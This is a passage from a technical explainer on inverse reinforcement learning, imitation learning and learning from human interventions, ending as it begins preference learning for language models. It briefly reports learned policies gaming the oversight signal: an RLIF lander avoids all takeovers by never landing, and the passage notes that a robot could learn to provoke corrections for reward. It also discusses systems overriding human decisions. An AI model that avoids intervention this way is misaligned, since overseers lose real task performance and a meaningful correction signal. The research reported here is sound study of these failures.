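Loosening the constraints that define the feasible set allows for mistakes. Suppose one driver takes A and is at most 2 minutes worse off than on the best road, with each point of danger counted as t minutes. Comparing A with B gives 10 + 3t ≤ 14 + t + 2, so a point of danger is worth at most 3 minutes. Another driver takes C and is at most 4 minutes worse off. Comparing C with B gives 20 ≤ 14 + t + 4, so a point is worth at least 2 minutes. Values between 2 and 3 satisfy both bounds, and for all of them the best road is B, which neither driver took.

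Adding a demonstrator can shrink the set of cost functions that satisfy every demonstrator's limit, but never enlarge it. Kim and colleagues prove that this set leads to nearly optimal behaviour if either some mixture of the demonstrators is close to optimal and their limits are tight, or the demonstrators are varied enough that every seriously wrong cost function violates at least one demonstrator's limit.

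The limits exclude a contrary planner whose choices are far from the best under the reversed costs, but not the habit, because zero costs fit any behaviour. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the cost function in the set that gives the demonstrators the largest advantage over a baseline known to be much worse, such as random behaviour or a language model before fine-tuning. The answer depends on the baseline. If the baseline were a road that takes 25 minutes and has a danger score of 4, this rule would make a point of danger equal to 3 minutes, the top of the range, whatever its true value.

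The experiments used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that move a traveller to another square. In one test, each new demonstrator knew how to use one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. In the other, each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal, and no two knew the same one, so none was close to optimal. The scores measure how far the truly best policy falls short under the learned rewards, so lower is better.

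| Demonstrators and method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled, feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled, maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each, feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each, maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

Maximum entropy hardly improved in the second test because it fits the demonstrators' pooled behaviour, and almost all of them behaved wrongly at any given portal. The feasible set improved because a demonstrator who uses one portal well rules out cost functions that would make using that portal a mistake.

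They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to judge solutions to arithmetic problems that required up to five calls to software tools. Each of five demonstrators could use only one of the five tools. The judge preferred a perfect solution to a nearly perfect one in 64% of cases with one demonstrator and 75% with five. With maximum entropy, the average was 32%, which is worse than guessing.

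In both experiments, the demonstrators' skills complemented each other. If they all shared a mistake, as people often do, nobody's behaviour would contradict it. The method also depends on the declared limits. In the road example, if a point of danger is really worth 2.5 minutes, the driver on A is 1 minute worse off than on B, and a declared limit of half a minute would exclude the true value. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on separate data. That requires some other way to recognise good performance, so the method still relies on an assumption about human mistakes, made through the choice of limits and checks.

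### What this means for learning human values

Paul Christiano has made a similar point about AI systems meant to act on human values. Even with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do in every situation, we still would not know how to work out what the person wants, because that requires a model of the person's mistakes. A perfect model of the behaviour would only let a system imitate the person, mistakes included.

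Shah expects the impossibility result to matter more in theory than in practice. But by 2019 Shah was no longer optimistic about inferring all human values accurately enough for a machine to optimise them as far as possible. Shah would prefer systems that start with an adequate understanding of people's preferences and keep learning as they act.

These views are compatible, and which matters more depends on how much power the system has and whether people can correct it. A navigation app that slightly undervalues safety will choose some worse routes, but drivers can ignore it. A more powerful system could do much more harm with the same error. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if a person falls short of the best behaviour under the inferred costs, a system that minimises those costs can lower them by overriding the person's decisions. That could help a driver who has never heard of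 road B, but it could be disastrous if the driver has a reason to avoid B and the system wrongly attributes the choice to ignorance.

Behaviour is still useful evidence of what people want, but interpreting it requires assumptions about their mistakes, which must come from sources other than the behaviour itself. Skalse and Abate recommend examining learned rewards carefully, using other data alongside behaviour, and planning in ways that allow for errors in the reward. For example, asking the driver on road A a single question could show whether they had rejected B or never heard of it.

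## Learning Q-values instead of costs from the same demonstrations

Learners make mistakes, as demonstrators do, and how serious those mistakes are depends partly on what the learner learned from the demonstrations. Most of the methods described so far learn a cost function and then plan or practise with it. A learner can instead learn Q-values, or a score function that ranks actions in the same order, and take the action with the lowest value in each state without planning.

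### Loop and Cliff

Loop, one of two small test worlds, is the earlier example from Swamy and colleagues' lecture. In it, two learners leave the expert's home state by mistake on 1% of their steps there, and each step in the away state has a cost of 1. The demonstrations don't include a way back because the expert never leaves the home state.

Over 100 steps, the learner that always returns immediately loses about 1 step and the learner that never returns loses about 37, but we cannot distinguish them using demonstrations alone.

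As the task gets longer, losses also grow faster for the learner that never returns. With an error rate of 0.1%, it loses 4.9 steps out of 100 but 18.8 out of 200, almost four times as many. The learner that returns loses 0.1 steps out of 100 and 0.2 out of 200. Researchers call the faster growth "compounding errors".

In Cliff, the wrong action takes the learner over an edge. Every remaining step then costs 1, and no action leads back, so even the expert could not recover.

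### Three ways to add up the same gap

The performance difference lemma, which Sham Kakade and John Langford published in 2002, rewrites the imitation gap in terms of Q-values. Suppose the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert then finishes the task, at an expected total cost of J_t. J₀ is the expert's own cost and J_T is the learner's, so

J(π) − J(πᴱ) = (J₁ − J₀) + (J₂ − J₁) + … + (J_T − J_{T−1}).

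In both J_t and J_{t−1}, the learner acts until step t, so it reaches the same states. At step t, one version takes the learner's action and the other takes the expert's. The expert finishes both. Each bracket is therefore a difference between two of the expert's Q-values:

J(π) − J(πᴱ) = sum over t of E( Q_E(s, a) − Q_E(s, aᴱ) ), with s from the learner's trajectories.

Here a is the learner's action and aᴱ is the expert's. If the expert acts first and the learner finishes, the same argument gives

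J(π) − J(πᴱ) = sum over t of E( Q_π(s, a) − Q_π(s, aᴱ) ), with s from the expert's trajectories.

On the farm, the expert takes the track at a cost of 6. Suppose a learner enters the meadow and keeps trying to cross the mud until it gets through, at an expected cost of 10. If the expert would head for the bend from the meadow, the difference of 4 between their costs can be calculated as a sum in three ways.

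| What to compare | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Costs along each trajectory | (2 + 2 × 4) − (3 + 3) = 4 |
| The learner's Q-values in the expert's states | (10 − 6) at the gate + 0 at the bend = 4 |
| The expert's Q-values in the learner's states | (7 − 6) at the gate + 2 × (6.5 − 5) in the meadow = 4 |

In practice, the learner knows neither the costs nor the Q-values, so it tries to keep the difference small under every function in some class, as in the road game. Swamy and colleagues (2021) showed that each comparison needs different data and gives a different guarantee. The bounds below omit constant factors and assume costs of at most 1 per step.

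| What to compare | Practice in the environment | Expert who answers questions | Bound on the imitation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs on the learner's own trajectories | Needed | Not needed | εT |
| Q-values on the expert's states | Not needed | Not needed | εT² |
| The expert's Q-values on the learner's states | Needed | Needed | εHT |

The bound for costs is the one already proved for the game, with ε as the learner's worst average gap per step. On the expert's states, ε measures how much the learner's actions differ from the expert's. Demonstrations don't show what happens after a wrong action, so the bound must allow for each wrong action adding as much as T to the total cost.

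If the expert can say what to do in the states the learner reaches, a wrong action adds at most H to the total cost. H, the recoverability constant, is the most that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In Loop, H is 1 because the expert would return home in one step. In Cliff, H is as large as T, so asking the expert does not improve the bound.

Suppose a learner in Cliff falls on its first step with probability 10% and otherwise makes no mistakes in 100 steps. Averaged over the expert's states, its actions differ from the expert's only 0.1% of the time (ε = 0.001), but its expected cost is about 10, which is εT². Comparing costs on its own trajectories gives a difference of 0.1 per step, a hundred times that ε. The difference would drop to 0.001 only if the learner fell just once in a thousand tasks. The better bound for costs doesn't make Cliff easy,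 because a small ε is much harder to reach when it measures the difference in costs.

### DAgger and an expert who answers questions

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It uses an expert who can name the right action in any state:

1. Train a policy to copy the expert's demonstrations.
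2. Run the policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Have the expert name the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on everything.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best in separate tests.

In Loop, the learner soon reaches the away state, where the expert tells it to go back. DAgger counts disagreements with the expert instead of estimating Q-values. Each disagreement contributes at most H, so the lemma gives the bound εHT, where ε is now the fraction of the learner's own states in which it disagrees with the expert.

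Each new policy is the one that would have done best on all the data so far, a strategy that an opponent can exploit in some games. Ross and colleagues' guarantee therefore requires a strongly convex loss, which curves enough that a few new examples move the best policy only slightly.

One test of DAgger used Super Tux Kart, a racing game, with a track that floats in space. A policy cloned from a human expert's driving kept falling off however many laps the expert drove, because the laps were all similar and showed no recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger training, with one lap per round, the kart never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before reaching obstacles. The cloned policy often got stuck against them because it had no example of how to get unstuck. DAgger's policies learned to get unstuck, and covered about 3,000 of the roughly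 4,250 units of distance in each stage.

Copying the expert's actions can fail even when the learner can ask the expert what to do in every state. Swamy and colleagues simulated a drone flying through a forest, with an expert that passed trees sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. DAgger learned the average of the two and crashed into the first tree. A version of DAgger that compared actions by how well they avoided trees, regardless of which way the drone turned, got through the forest.

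### When copying is enough

The T² bound describes the worst case, and cloned policies often do better. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied cloning that minimizes the logarithmic loss, which makes the expert's actions as likely as possible under the learned policy. They bound the probability p that the learner's whole trajectory departs from the expert's, rather than the error rate at each step. The gap is then at most pT.

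With a fixed number of demonstrations, this gives a gap proportional to T if the expert always takes the same action in the same state, the learner's policy class contains the expert's policy, and the same parameters are used at every time step. Without further assumptions, letting the learner ask the expert questions cannot improve on this rate. In Loop, for example, longer demonstrations contain more examples of staying home, so the learner's error rate should fall as the task gets longer.

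Foster and colleagues show that when experts vary their actions, the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy can grow with T² instead of T. They also expect that the instability practitioners report with clones is real, and think the usual theoretical assumptions are too coarse to explain it.

The problem may not show up on common benchmarks. On two simulated walking tasks, Swamy and colleagues found that a cloned policy trained on enough data recovered the best policy. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) calls for benchmarks of moderate difficulty, where cloning fails but recovery is possible.

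Errors can also compound faster than T². The T² bound is based on how often an action is wrong, but a robot's motor commands are nearly always slightly wrong, and the physics may amplify a small deviation at every step. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that the error of a policy that uses only the current state can double with each step, and that predicting actions from past states reduces this growth.

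Noise in the demonstrations has a similar effect. If each action has a 5% chance of being corrupted, only 0.6% of 100-step demonstrations have no errors. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) proves that when the expert is noisy in this way, the error of every method that uses only recorded data can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

Many robots now run several planned actions before taking a new observation. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) found that after an error enters such a system, replanning from the new state often stops the error from growing but rarely makes it shrink reliably. It concludes that recovery has to be trained explicitly. DAgger remains a standard way to do this, according to *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026).

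### When a road closes

A Q-value depends on where an action leads and on what the learner will do afterwards, so it can become wrong even when the costs stay the same.

Suppose the last stretch of track between the bend and the barn closes, so a robot at the bend can only turn back to the gate.

| State | Action | Cost | Old Q-value | New Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | Take the track | 3 | 6 | 16 |
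| Gate | Enter the meadow | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Bend | Turn back | 3 | – | 13 |
| Meadow | Drive over to the bend | 2 | 5 | 15 |
| Meadow | Try the mud | 4 | 6.5 | 8 |

Closing the track changes every Q-value in the table but none of the costs. A robot that has the costs and the new map plans a new route through the mud. A robot with the old Q-values takes the track, finds it closed and turns back to the gate. At the gate, the old Q-value for the track is still the lower one, so the robot takes the track again and drives back and forth forever.

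Q-values are also harder to learn, because the class of possible Q-functions has to cover the dynamics and every policy the learner might follow. Once they are learned, though, choosing an action takes almost no computation, which makes the extra difficulty worthwhile on a farm that never changes.

### SQIL and IQ-Learn

Learning Q-values can also simplify training by removing the need to train a critic and a policy against each other, which is unstable. *SQIL* (2019) assigns a constant reward of 1 to every step in the demonstrations and 0 to every step the learner takes, and runs ordinary Q-learning. It performed about as well as Ho and Ermon's method on a range of tasks.

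But as the learner improves, more and more of its steps resemble the expert's and still receive zero reward. Swamy and colleagues describe SQIL as a game in which the critic never updates. SQIL therefore loses the usual guarantees, and the designer has to stop training before performance collapses.

*IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) keeps the game but uses only one function, Q. In soft value iteration, the method behind the taxi model, Q alone determines V and the best policy, exp( V(s) − Q(s, a) ).

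The soft Bellman equation, Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ E( V(s′) ), can be rearranged to give the cost:

c(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E( V(s′) ).

Any function Q therefore defines both a cost function and the best policy for it. That policy's total cost, less its reward for entropy, is V at the starting state s₀. The two-player game becomes a single maximisation over Q:

E( V(s₀) ) − J(πᴱ, c) − penalty(c).

The penalty keeps the costs from growing without limit. One version uses the average squared cost of the expert's steps. Garg and colleagues prove that this objective has a single peak when Q can be any function. That guarantee does not extend to neural networks, but training no longer requires optimizing two models against each other. The change added about 15 lines of code to standard Q-learning programs.

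In 2021, IQ-Learn outperformed earlier methods on common benchmarks. The table gives scores after training with one demonstration and practice in the environment, where higher scores are better.

| Body | Ho and Ermon's critic | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,253 | 3,546 | 3,533 |
| Half-cheetah | 3,080 | 5,077 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 4,014 | 5,134 | 5,275 |
| Ant | 2,299 | 4,363 | 4,700 |
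| Humanoid | 233 | 5,227 | 5,313 |

Given 20 demonstrations of Atari games played from the screen image, IQ-Learn matched the expert on Space Invaders and came close on Pong and Breakout. It needed about 300,000 steps of practice, while Ho and Ermon's method still performed near random level after a million. IQ-Learn can also learn without practice. On Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum, it matched the expert after learning from a single recorded trajectory.

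### Which cost IQ-Learn finds

On the hopper, the costs derived from Q had a correlation of 0.99 with the true costs, but Kang's 2026 analysis shows that the method does not identify the true cost in general.

If we add up the costs c = Q − γ E( V(s′) ) along the expert's trajectory, with later steps discounted, the values of V cancel between neighbouring steps. The first two terms of the objective become

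E( V(s₀) ) − J(πᴱ, c) = E( log π(a₀ | s₀) + γ log π(a₁ | s₁) + … ),

where the states and actions come from the expert. This is the log probability of the expert's actions, which behavioural cloning also maximises. With unlimited expert data, only the penalty distinguishes IQ-Learn from a clone.

Adding any number b(s) to all the Q-values in state s leaves the policy unchanged but replaces the cost with a shaped version. Those two terms stay the same, so only the penalty determines which of the shaped costs is learned. Kang calls this a preference of the penalty, not statistical identification.

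The farm example shows how this preference can mislead. Along the track, the squared costs add up to 18 for the true costs and 2 for the lowered costs of 1 per stretch. They add up to 36 for the prepaid costs, which count the second stretch of gravel in advance. The lowered costs are smaller for every action, so they have the smallest penalty of the three whichever routes the expert takes. But with these costs, the robot took the wrong route when a tree fell across the track.

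Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the recovered rewards depend on the dynamics and do not transfer easily. After a road closes, a planner that uses these rewards may therefore make some of the same errors as one that uses stale Q-values.

Kang again remedies this by supplying a known cost for one action in each state. The Bellman equation for that action then fixes the level of Q.

Random outcomes make this harder. After one attempt at the mud, the robot is either at the barn, with a remaining cost of 0, or still in the meadow, with a remaining cost of 5. The correct Q-value of 6.5 is off by 2.5 either way, so a method that squares the error for each recorded outcome penalises the right answer. The GLADIUS algorithm avoids this by training a second function to predict the average value of the next state.

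### Learning Q first and costs afterwards

Two methods from 2026 learn Q-values first but return costs, or a distribution over them. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a diffusion policy, a model that turns random noise into an action in small steps. In training, the model learns how to change an action so that the expert would be more likely to take it. If the expert is entropy-regularised, that change lowers the Q-value. For example, if the expert is more likely to turn the wheel slightly further left, doing so must have a lower Q-value.

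Their method, LFIRL, has three stages, and each runs only once:

1. Fit a Q-function whose slopes match the diffusion policy's directions, and estimate V from it.
2. Choose a level for Q in each state, since the slopes show only how actions differ.
3. Read the costs from Q and V with the Bellman equation, and train a network to predict them.

The second stage chooses levels that keep the implied costs small and sets the value to zero in states where the task has ended. Removing this stage made the results worse on all the tasks tested. On the farm, however, the true, prepaid and lowered costs all give the barn a value of zero, so the choice between them would still depend on the preference for small costs.

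The researchers compared LFIRL with eight other methods on three simulated mazes and three tasks for a robot arm, hand or pusher. They measured the correlation between the learned and true rewards.

| Task | Hours, LFIRL | Hours, fastest other method | Hours, IQ-Learn | Correlation, LFIRL | Correlation, IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 0.43 | 1.38 | 6.88 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Medium maze | 1.07 | 2.65 | 10.10 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
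| Large maze | 1.80 | 3.05 | 10.88 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Kitchen | 1.87 | 3.33 | 13.72 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Pushing a block | 0.62 | 1.57 | 8.55 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Turning a pen | 1.71 | 3.79 | 14.88 | 0.79 | 0.47 |

LFIRL was the fastest method on every task and had the highest correlation on five of the six. IQ-Learn's average correlation was 0.53, far below its 0.99 on the hopper. LFIRL returns only a reward, so anyone who wants a policy still has to train one. It also did worse with fewer demonstrations. The correlations were measured in the original environments, so they don't show whether the rewards would still be right if the dynamics changed.

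*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) presents QVIRL, a Bayesian method that infers a distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. It starts with a prior over rewards, which expresses what the designer thinks likely, and updates it with the demonstrations. Earlier Bayesian methods often had to solve a planning problem for each candidate reward. QVIRL instead learns a distribution over Q-values and converts it to a distribution over rewards by applying the Bellman equation once.

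In tests on 100 random grids with 64 squares each, QVIRL learned from five demonstrations of five steps. Its 90% intervals contained the true reward in 90% of states, compared with 52% for AVRIL, an earlier method that keeps only a single estimate of Q. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the best policy scores 100, QVIRL's policies averaged 71, compared with 75 for a much slower sampling method and −22 for AVRIL.

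QVIRL also learned from the screen image in two Atari games. It scored 19.7 on Pong and 701 on Space Invaders. IQ-Learn scored 20.0 and 740, and the differences were within the margin of error.

Knowing the uncertainty in the rewards helped little in planning a cautious policy. In the grids, a policy planned for the worst tenth of plausible rewards scored 49.7 in those cases, compared with 49.0 for the ordinary policy. Under the true reward, the cautious policy scored 67, slightly worse than the ordinary policy.

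The uncertainty was more useful for deciding what to ask the expert. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the researchers used it to choose the situations from which the expert would demonstrate next. The learner then did substantially better than when they chose the situations at random.

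## A model racing car that learns from human interventions

DAgger needs an expert who can name the right action in every state the learner reaches. This is hard for a driver, because the car doesn't respond to the actions the driver names. It is more natural for the human to watch the car drive itself and take the wheel only when it drives badly. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) introduced Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), which learns from both when a human takes over and what the human then does. With EIL, a model car learned to avoid collisions from about one minute of human driving.

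### Copying only the recoveries

An earlier method, *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), lets the human decide when to take over and when to hand control back ("HG" stands for "human-gated"). Some versions of DAgger switch control between the human and the learner from one moment to the next. Drivers feel this as a lag in the steering and may overcorrect. HG-DAgger gives the human uninterrupted control during each recovery, and adds only the human's actions from these recoveries to DAgger's growing training set.

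On a simulated road with parked cars, policies trained with HG-DAgger collided less often and left the road less often than policies trained with DAgger or behavioural cloning. DAgger became unstable in later rounds, when the learner had control more of the time.

But a learner can copy every recovery perfectly and still need the human to intervene. Suppose a car can turn left or right at a junction. A left turn leads to a second junction, where the human always takes over and steers left again. HG-DAgger learns to steer left at the second junction, but its data gives it no reason to avoid the first left turn, so the human may have to take over on every trip. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) use an example like this in *Expert Intervention Learning* to argue that the learner also needs data from the rest of the drive.

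### Three constraints on a score

Their car was one tenth of full size. At each step, it chose among 64 short manoeuvres, each 15 steps or about 3 metres long, and drove only the first step before choosing again. It picked the manoeuvre with the lowest score Q(s, a), which was a weighted sum of four features and a constant. The features measured whether the manoeuvre crossed a boundary, how sharply it curved, how close it came to obstacles and how far it strayed from a reference path.

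EIL assumes that the human tolerates any driving that is good enough and takes over as soon as it is not. Each moment then gives a constraint on the score, with B as the threshold between good and bad:

- While the human leaves the car alone, Q(s, a) ≤ B.
- In the last steps before a takeover, Q(s, a) > B.
- While the human drives, Q(s, aᴱ) < Q(s, a′) for every manoeuvre a′ other than the human's, aᴱ.

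Real data may not satisfy all the constraints, so each has a loss that grows with the size of the violation:

- good steps: max( 0, Q(s, a) − B )
- bad steps: max( 0, B − Q(s, a) )
- human steps: the sum over a′ of max( 0, Q(s, aᴱ) − Q(s, a′) )

The learner minimises the sum of these losses, with the last one multiplied by λ. Spencer and colleagues set B to 0 and λ to 1, and marked the 15 steps before each takeover as bad. After each drive, they refitted the weights to all the data, as DAgger does. A similar no-regret argument gives an upper bound on the expected loss of at least one of the policies, on the states it reaches itself. The bound is the average loss of the best fixed weights in hindsight plus the average regret.

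### One short episode

In a simplified example, the car's cost function has two features, closeness to the nearest wall and curvature. It starts with bad weights of −0.5 on closeness and 1 on curvature, plus a constant of 0.2, so being near a wall lowers the cost and turning raises it. The car drives straight down a corridor towards a corner until the human takes over and turns sharply right.

| Moment and manoeuvre | Closeness | Curvature | Score before training | Score after training |
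|---|---|---|---|---|
| No takeover: straight | 0.1 | 0 | 0.15 | −0.40 |
| Just before the takeover: straight | 0.8 | 0 | −0.20 | 0.30 |
| Takeover: sharp right (human's choice) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Takeover: gentle right | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Takeover: straight | 1.0 | 0 | −0.30 | 0.50 |

Before training, the good step has a loss of 0.15 and the bad step a loss of 0.20. The human's turn scores 0.50 more than the gentle turn and 0.85 more than going straight, so its loss is 1.35. The three losses add up to 1.70. Weights of 1 on closeness and 0.2 on curvature, with a constant of −0.5, satisfy every constraint and reduce the total loss to zero.

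Giving every manoeuvre a score of zero makes all three losses zero, even though it violates the strict inequalities. Similarly, zero costs explain any behaviour. Requiring the scores to differ by a small margin, as the method used for Crusher did with paths, would rule out all-zero scores.

### Scores that are not Q-values

Spencer and colleagues point out that their function isn't defined in terms of reward and need not satisfy the Bellman equation. We therefore can't recover a cost for each step from the scores, as we can with IQ-Learn.

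Suppose the bad step in the episode came directly after the good one. Subtracting the later score from the earlier one, as we would with Q-values, gives a cost of −0.40 − 0.30 = −0.70, so the car would appear to earn a reward for driving into trouble. This happens wherever a good step leads directly to a bad one, because a score of at most 0 minus a score above 0 is always negative.

Giving up the Bellman equation makes learning much simpler. The car needs a model of its motion to predict where each manoeuvre will take it over the next 3 metres, but the learner does not have to plan or estimate what happens after that. The learner can fit the weights directly to labelled steps, and a designer can add other kinds of feedback as further constraints.

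The drawback is that the score shows little beyond "good enough" or "not good enough". The good-step constraint doesn't rank two acceptable manoeuvres against each other. The car can use the score in another corridor because the features describe walls and curves. But adding up scores along two long routes would not show which is better, so a planner can't use them to find a new route when a road closes.

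### The right turn

The researchers trained the real car on a sharp right turn, in runs of up to 70 steps. The table shows how many steps each method needed before the car consistently avoided collisions, and how it drove after 24 runs. Jerkiness is the summed rate of change of the steering angle.

| Method | Steps driven by the human | Total steps | Jerkiness | Average distance from obstacles (m) |
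|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Over 1,680 | Over 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.341 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.437 |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.396 |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.675 |

The cloned policy never learned to avoid collisions reliably, even after 24 complete demonstrations. HG-DAgger learned fastest, with half as much total driving as EIL, but the car weaved. Spencer and colleagues attribute the weaving to HG-DAgger's training data, which consisted largely of abrupt recoveries. EIL also learned from the smooth stretches where nobody intervened, and its driving was almost as smooth as the human's.

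EIL's advantage here is therefore better driving, not less human effort. Its car also stayed slightly closer to obstacles than HG-DAgger's. The table gives one result per method with no measure of spread, so the smaller differences may not be meaningful.

### Strict, relaxed and inconsistent supervisors

In simulation, EIL did better than the other three methods for the same amount of expert driving. The simulated expert scored the learner's actions and took over whenever a score exceeded a threshold, which the researchers could change to make it intervene more or less readily. A strict expert did most of the driving, which kept the learner from making the varied mistakes it could have learned from. A very relaxed expert gave too little feedback. A threshold in between led to the lowest error.

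The expert's consistency also matters. The human in the right-turn experiment had trained to intervene at about the same level of danger each time. In a racing video game, the researchers instead used a neural network as the expert, and it often gave very different scores to scenes that looked alike. This put some bad steps in the good set and some good steps in the bad set. EIL and HG-DAgger at first needed fewer expert actions than DAgger, but then stopped improving because more data cannot fix contradictory labels.

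### Charging the learner for each takeover

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) returns to the Bellman equation. It assigns a cost of 1 to the step just before each takeover and 0 to every other step, then runs ordinary reinforcement learning. Each Q-value is now the expected number of future takeovers, with later ones discounted.

This also removes the need to choose how many steps before a takeover to label as bad. With a discount factor of 0.9, an action that makes a takeover certain five steps later has a Q-value of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If the learner finds a way to recover in between, that value falls, whereas EIL would still label all 15 steps as bad.

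The learner can also surpass a human who recognises bad driving but drives badly. In Luo and colleagues' simulations, the expert acted with one policy and judged the learner with a separate value function, so it could judge much better than it acted. The table compares four cases on a scale where 100 is the score of a good reference policy.

| Task and score of the simulated expert | RLIF | RLIF, takeovers at random times | HG-DAgger |
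|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen, 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Turning a pen, 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Hopper, 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 |
| Hopper, 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

When the experts were poor, HG-DAgger copied their poor actions, while RLIF learned from the timing of their interventions. When the researchers made the expert's judgement worse, RLIF's results got worse too. With a real human intervening, a robot arm learned to insert a peg into a tight hole with 100% success after six rounds, or about 20 minutes, and to unfold a cloth with 95% success after seven rounds.

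*Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches. It labels the human's actions as good and the actions the human overrode as bad, as EIL does, but then uses the Bellman equation to spread these values to unlabelled steps.

However, a policy can avoid takeovers without doing the task. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) simulated a spacecraft whose supervisor intervened only if the craft descended too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to stay away from the ground, which avoided every takeover but never landed the craft. Many policies had a takeover cost of zero, and the data provided no basis for choosing the useful ones.

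Their remedy, RIFT, adds a second cost for departing from an initial policy, such as one cloned from demonstrations. If this cost is small, the learner picks the policy closest to the initial one among those that avoid takeovers. In the example, the learner landed. RIFT did better than RLIF across their simulations, most clearly when the supervisor rarely intervened and the initial policy was good. As the theory predicts, it brought no real improvement when the initial policy had been trained only on takeovers.

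### When people actually take over

All these methods depend on an assumption about when people intervene. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, build theirs into an explicit model. A person is more likely to catch a robot's arm near a glass jar than near a plastic one, because the mistake would cost more. The person also has to guess what the robot is about to do. In terms of costs, the probability of a takeover is

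Φ( Q_R − Q(s, aᴱ) − k ),

where Q_R is the average Q-value of what the person expects the robot to do, aᴱ is the person's own preferred action, k is the effort of intervening, and Φ converts a number to a probability using the bell curve. If k is 1, the person takes over 16% of the time when the two actions are equally good, 50% when the robot's is worse by 1, and 98% when it is worse by 3.

MILE assumes a Boltzmann-rational person, whose action probabilities give the differences in Q-values. It can therefore fit a policy directly, without learning Q-values or costs. With MILE, a robot arm learned to put a block through a matching hole with 80% success after four rounds of three attempts each. In a study with 10 people, the model predicted takeovers better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds. But the model considers only the current state, and Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that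 people may wait to see whether the robot recovers.

People do seem to wait before intervening. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks. They took over after the robot had stopped making progress for a while, and its last action before a takeover was hardly worse than its actions at other times. People's corrections were worse than their own full demonstrations. Experiments with a simulated human that intervened based on progress ranked six learning methods in the same order as experiments with real people. The match was weaker when the simulated human reacted to single bad actions.

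When a human takes over late, EIL labels the mistakes made before the takeover as good. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) tested their own version of EIL on a simulated motorway with human supervisors. The car left the road or crashed in every run, compared with 85% of runs with HG-DAgger. But on a roundabout and at an intersection, it did so slightly less often with EIL than with HG-DAgger.

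Zhu and colleagues asked supervisors to grade how late each takeover was, from 1 for a minor mistake to 4 for a crash they could not prevent. Their method learns a cost for each step from these grades, and it cut the motorway figure to 34%. Even with rough grades set in advance, the figure was 58%.

### Corrections as hints on real robots

If people's corrections are late and imperfect, a robot should not copy them too closely. Q-OIL, the method Teegavarapu and colleagues propose, rewards the robot for completing the task and gives it a small extra reward for corrected actions, so that it explores near them. It leaves the extra reward out of the Q-values of earlier steps, because otherwise the robot could learn to make mistakes that prompt a correction.

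They used it to improve a pretrained model that controls two robot arms from camera images and written instructions. The robot put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50% of 30 attempts, compared with none for a method that combined reinforcement learning with copying the corrections. It poured coffee beans from a test tube in 70% of 10 attempts, compared with 30% for the other method.

Corrections may also be reliable in some respects and not in others. For example, people plugging in a charger might always correct its height the same way but vary in how they move the arm forward. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) predicts both the usual correction and its variation for each part of the movement. The robot must stay close to the usual correction where people are consistent, but is freer to find a better action where they vary. A 1-millimetre deviation counts 25 times as much where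 corrections typically vary by 1 millimetre as where they vary by 5.

Across three real tasks and one simulated task, BEE succeeded in 91% of attempts on average. A method that used the corrections without this distinction succeeded in 57.5% with the same amount of practice. On the phone-charging task, that method's success rate rose from 58% to 97% with about three times as much data, so part of BEE's advantage is that it learns from less data.

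## Preferences between answers of a language model

A person has to know how to drive to take over a car and correct it. Judging usually takes less skill than correcting. Many people who couldn't write a good summary of a long discussion can still say which of two summaries is better. Developers of language models therefore collect preferences by having a model write two answers to the same prompt and asking a person to pick the better one. As with demonstrations, a learner can use these choices to find a cost function and then optimise it, or to learn a policy directly.

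### From a choice to a probability

Most methods turn a choice into a learning signal with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If c(x, y) is the cost of answer y to prompt x, the Bradley-Terry model gives

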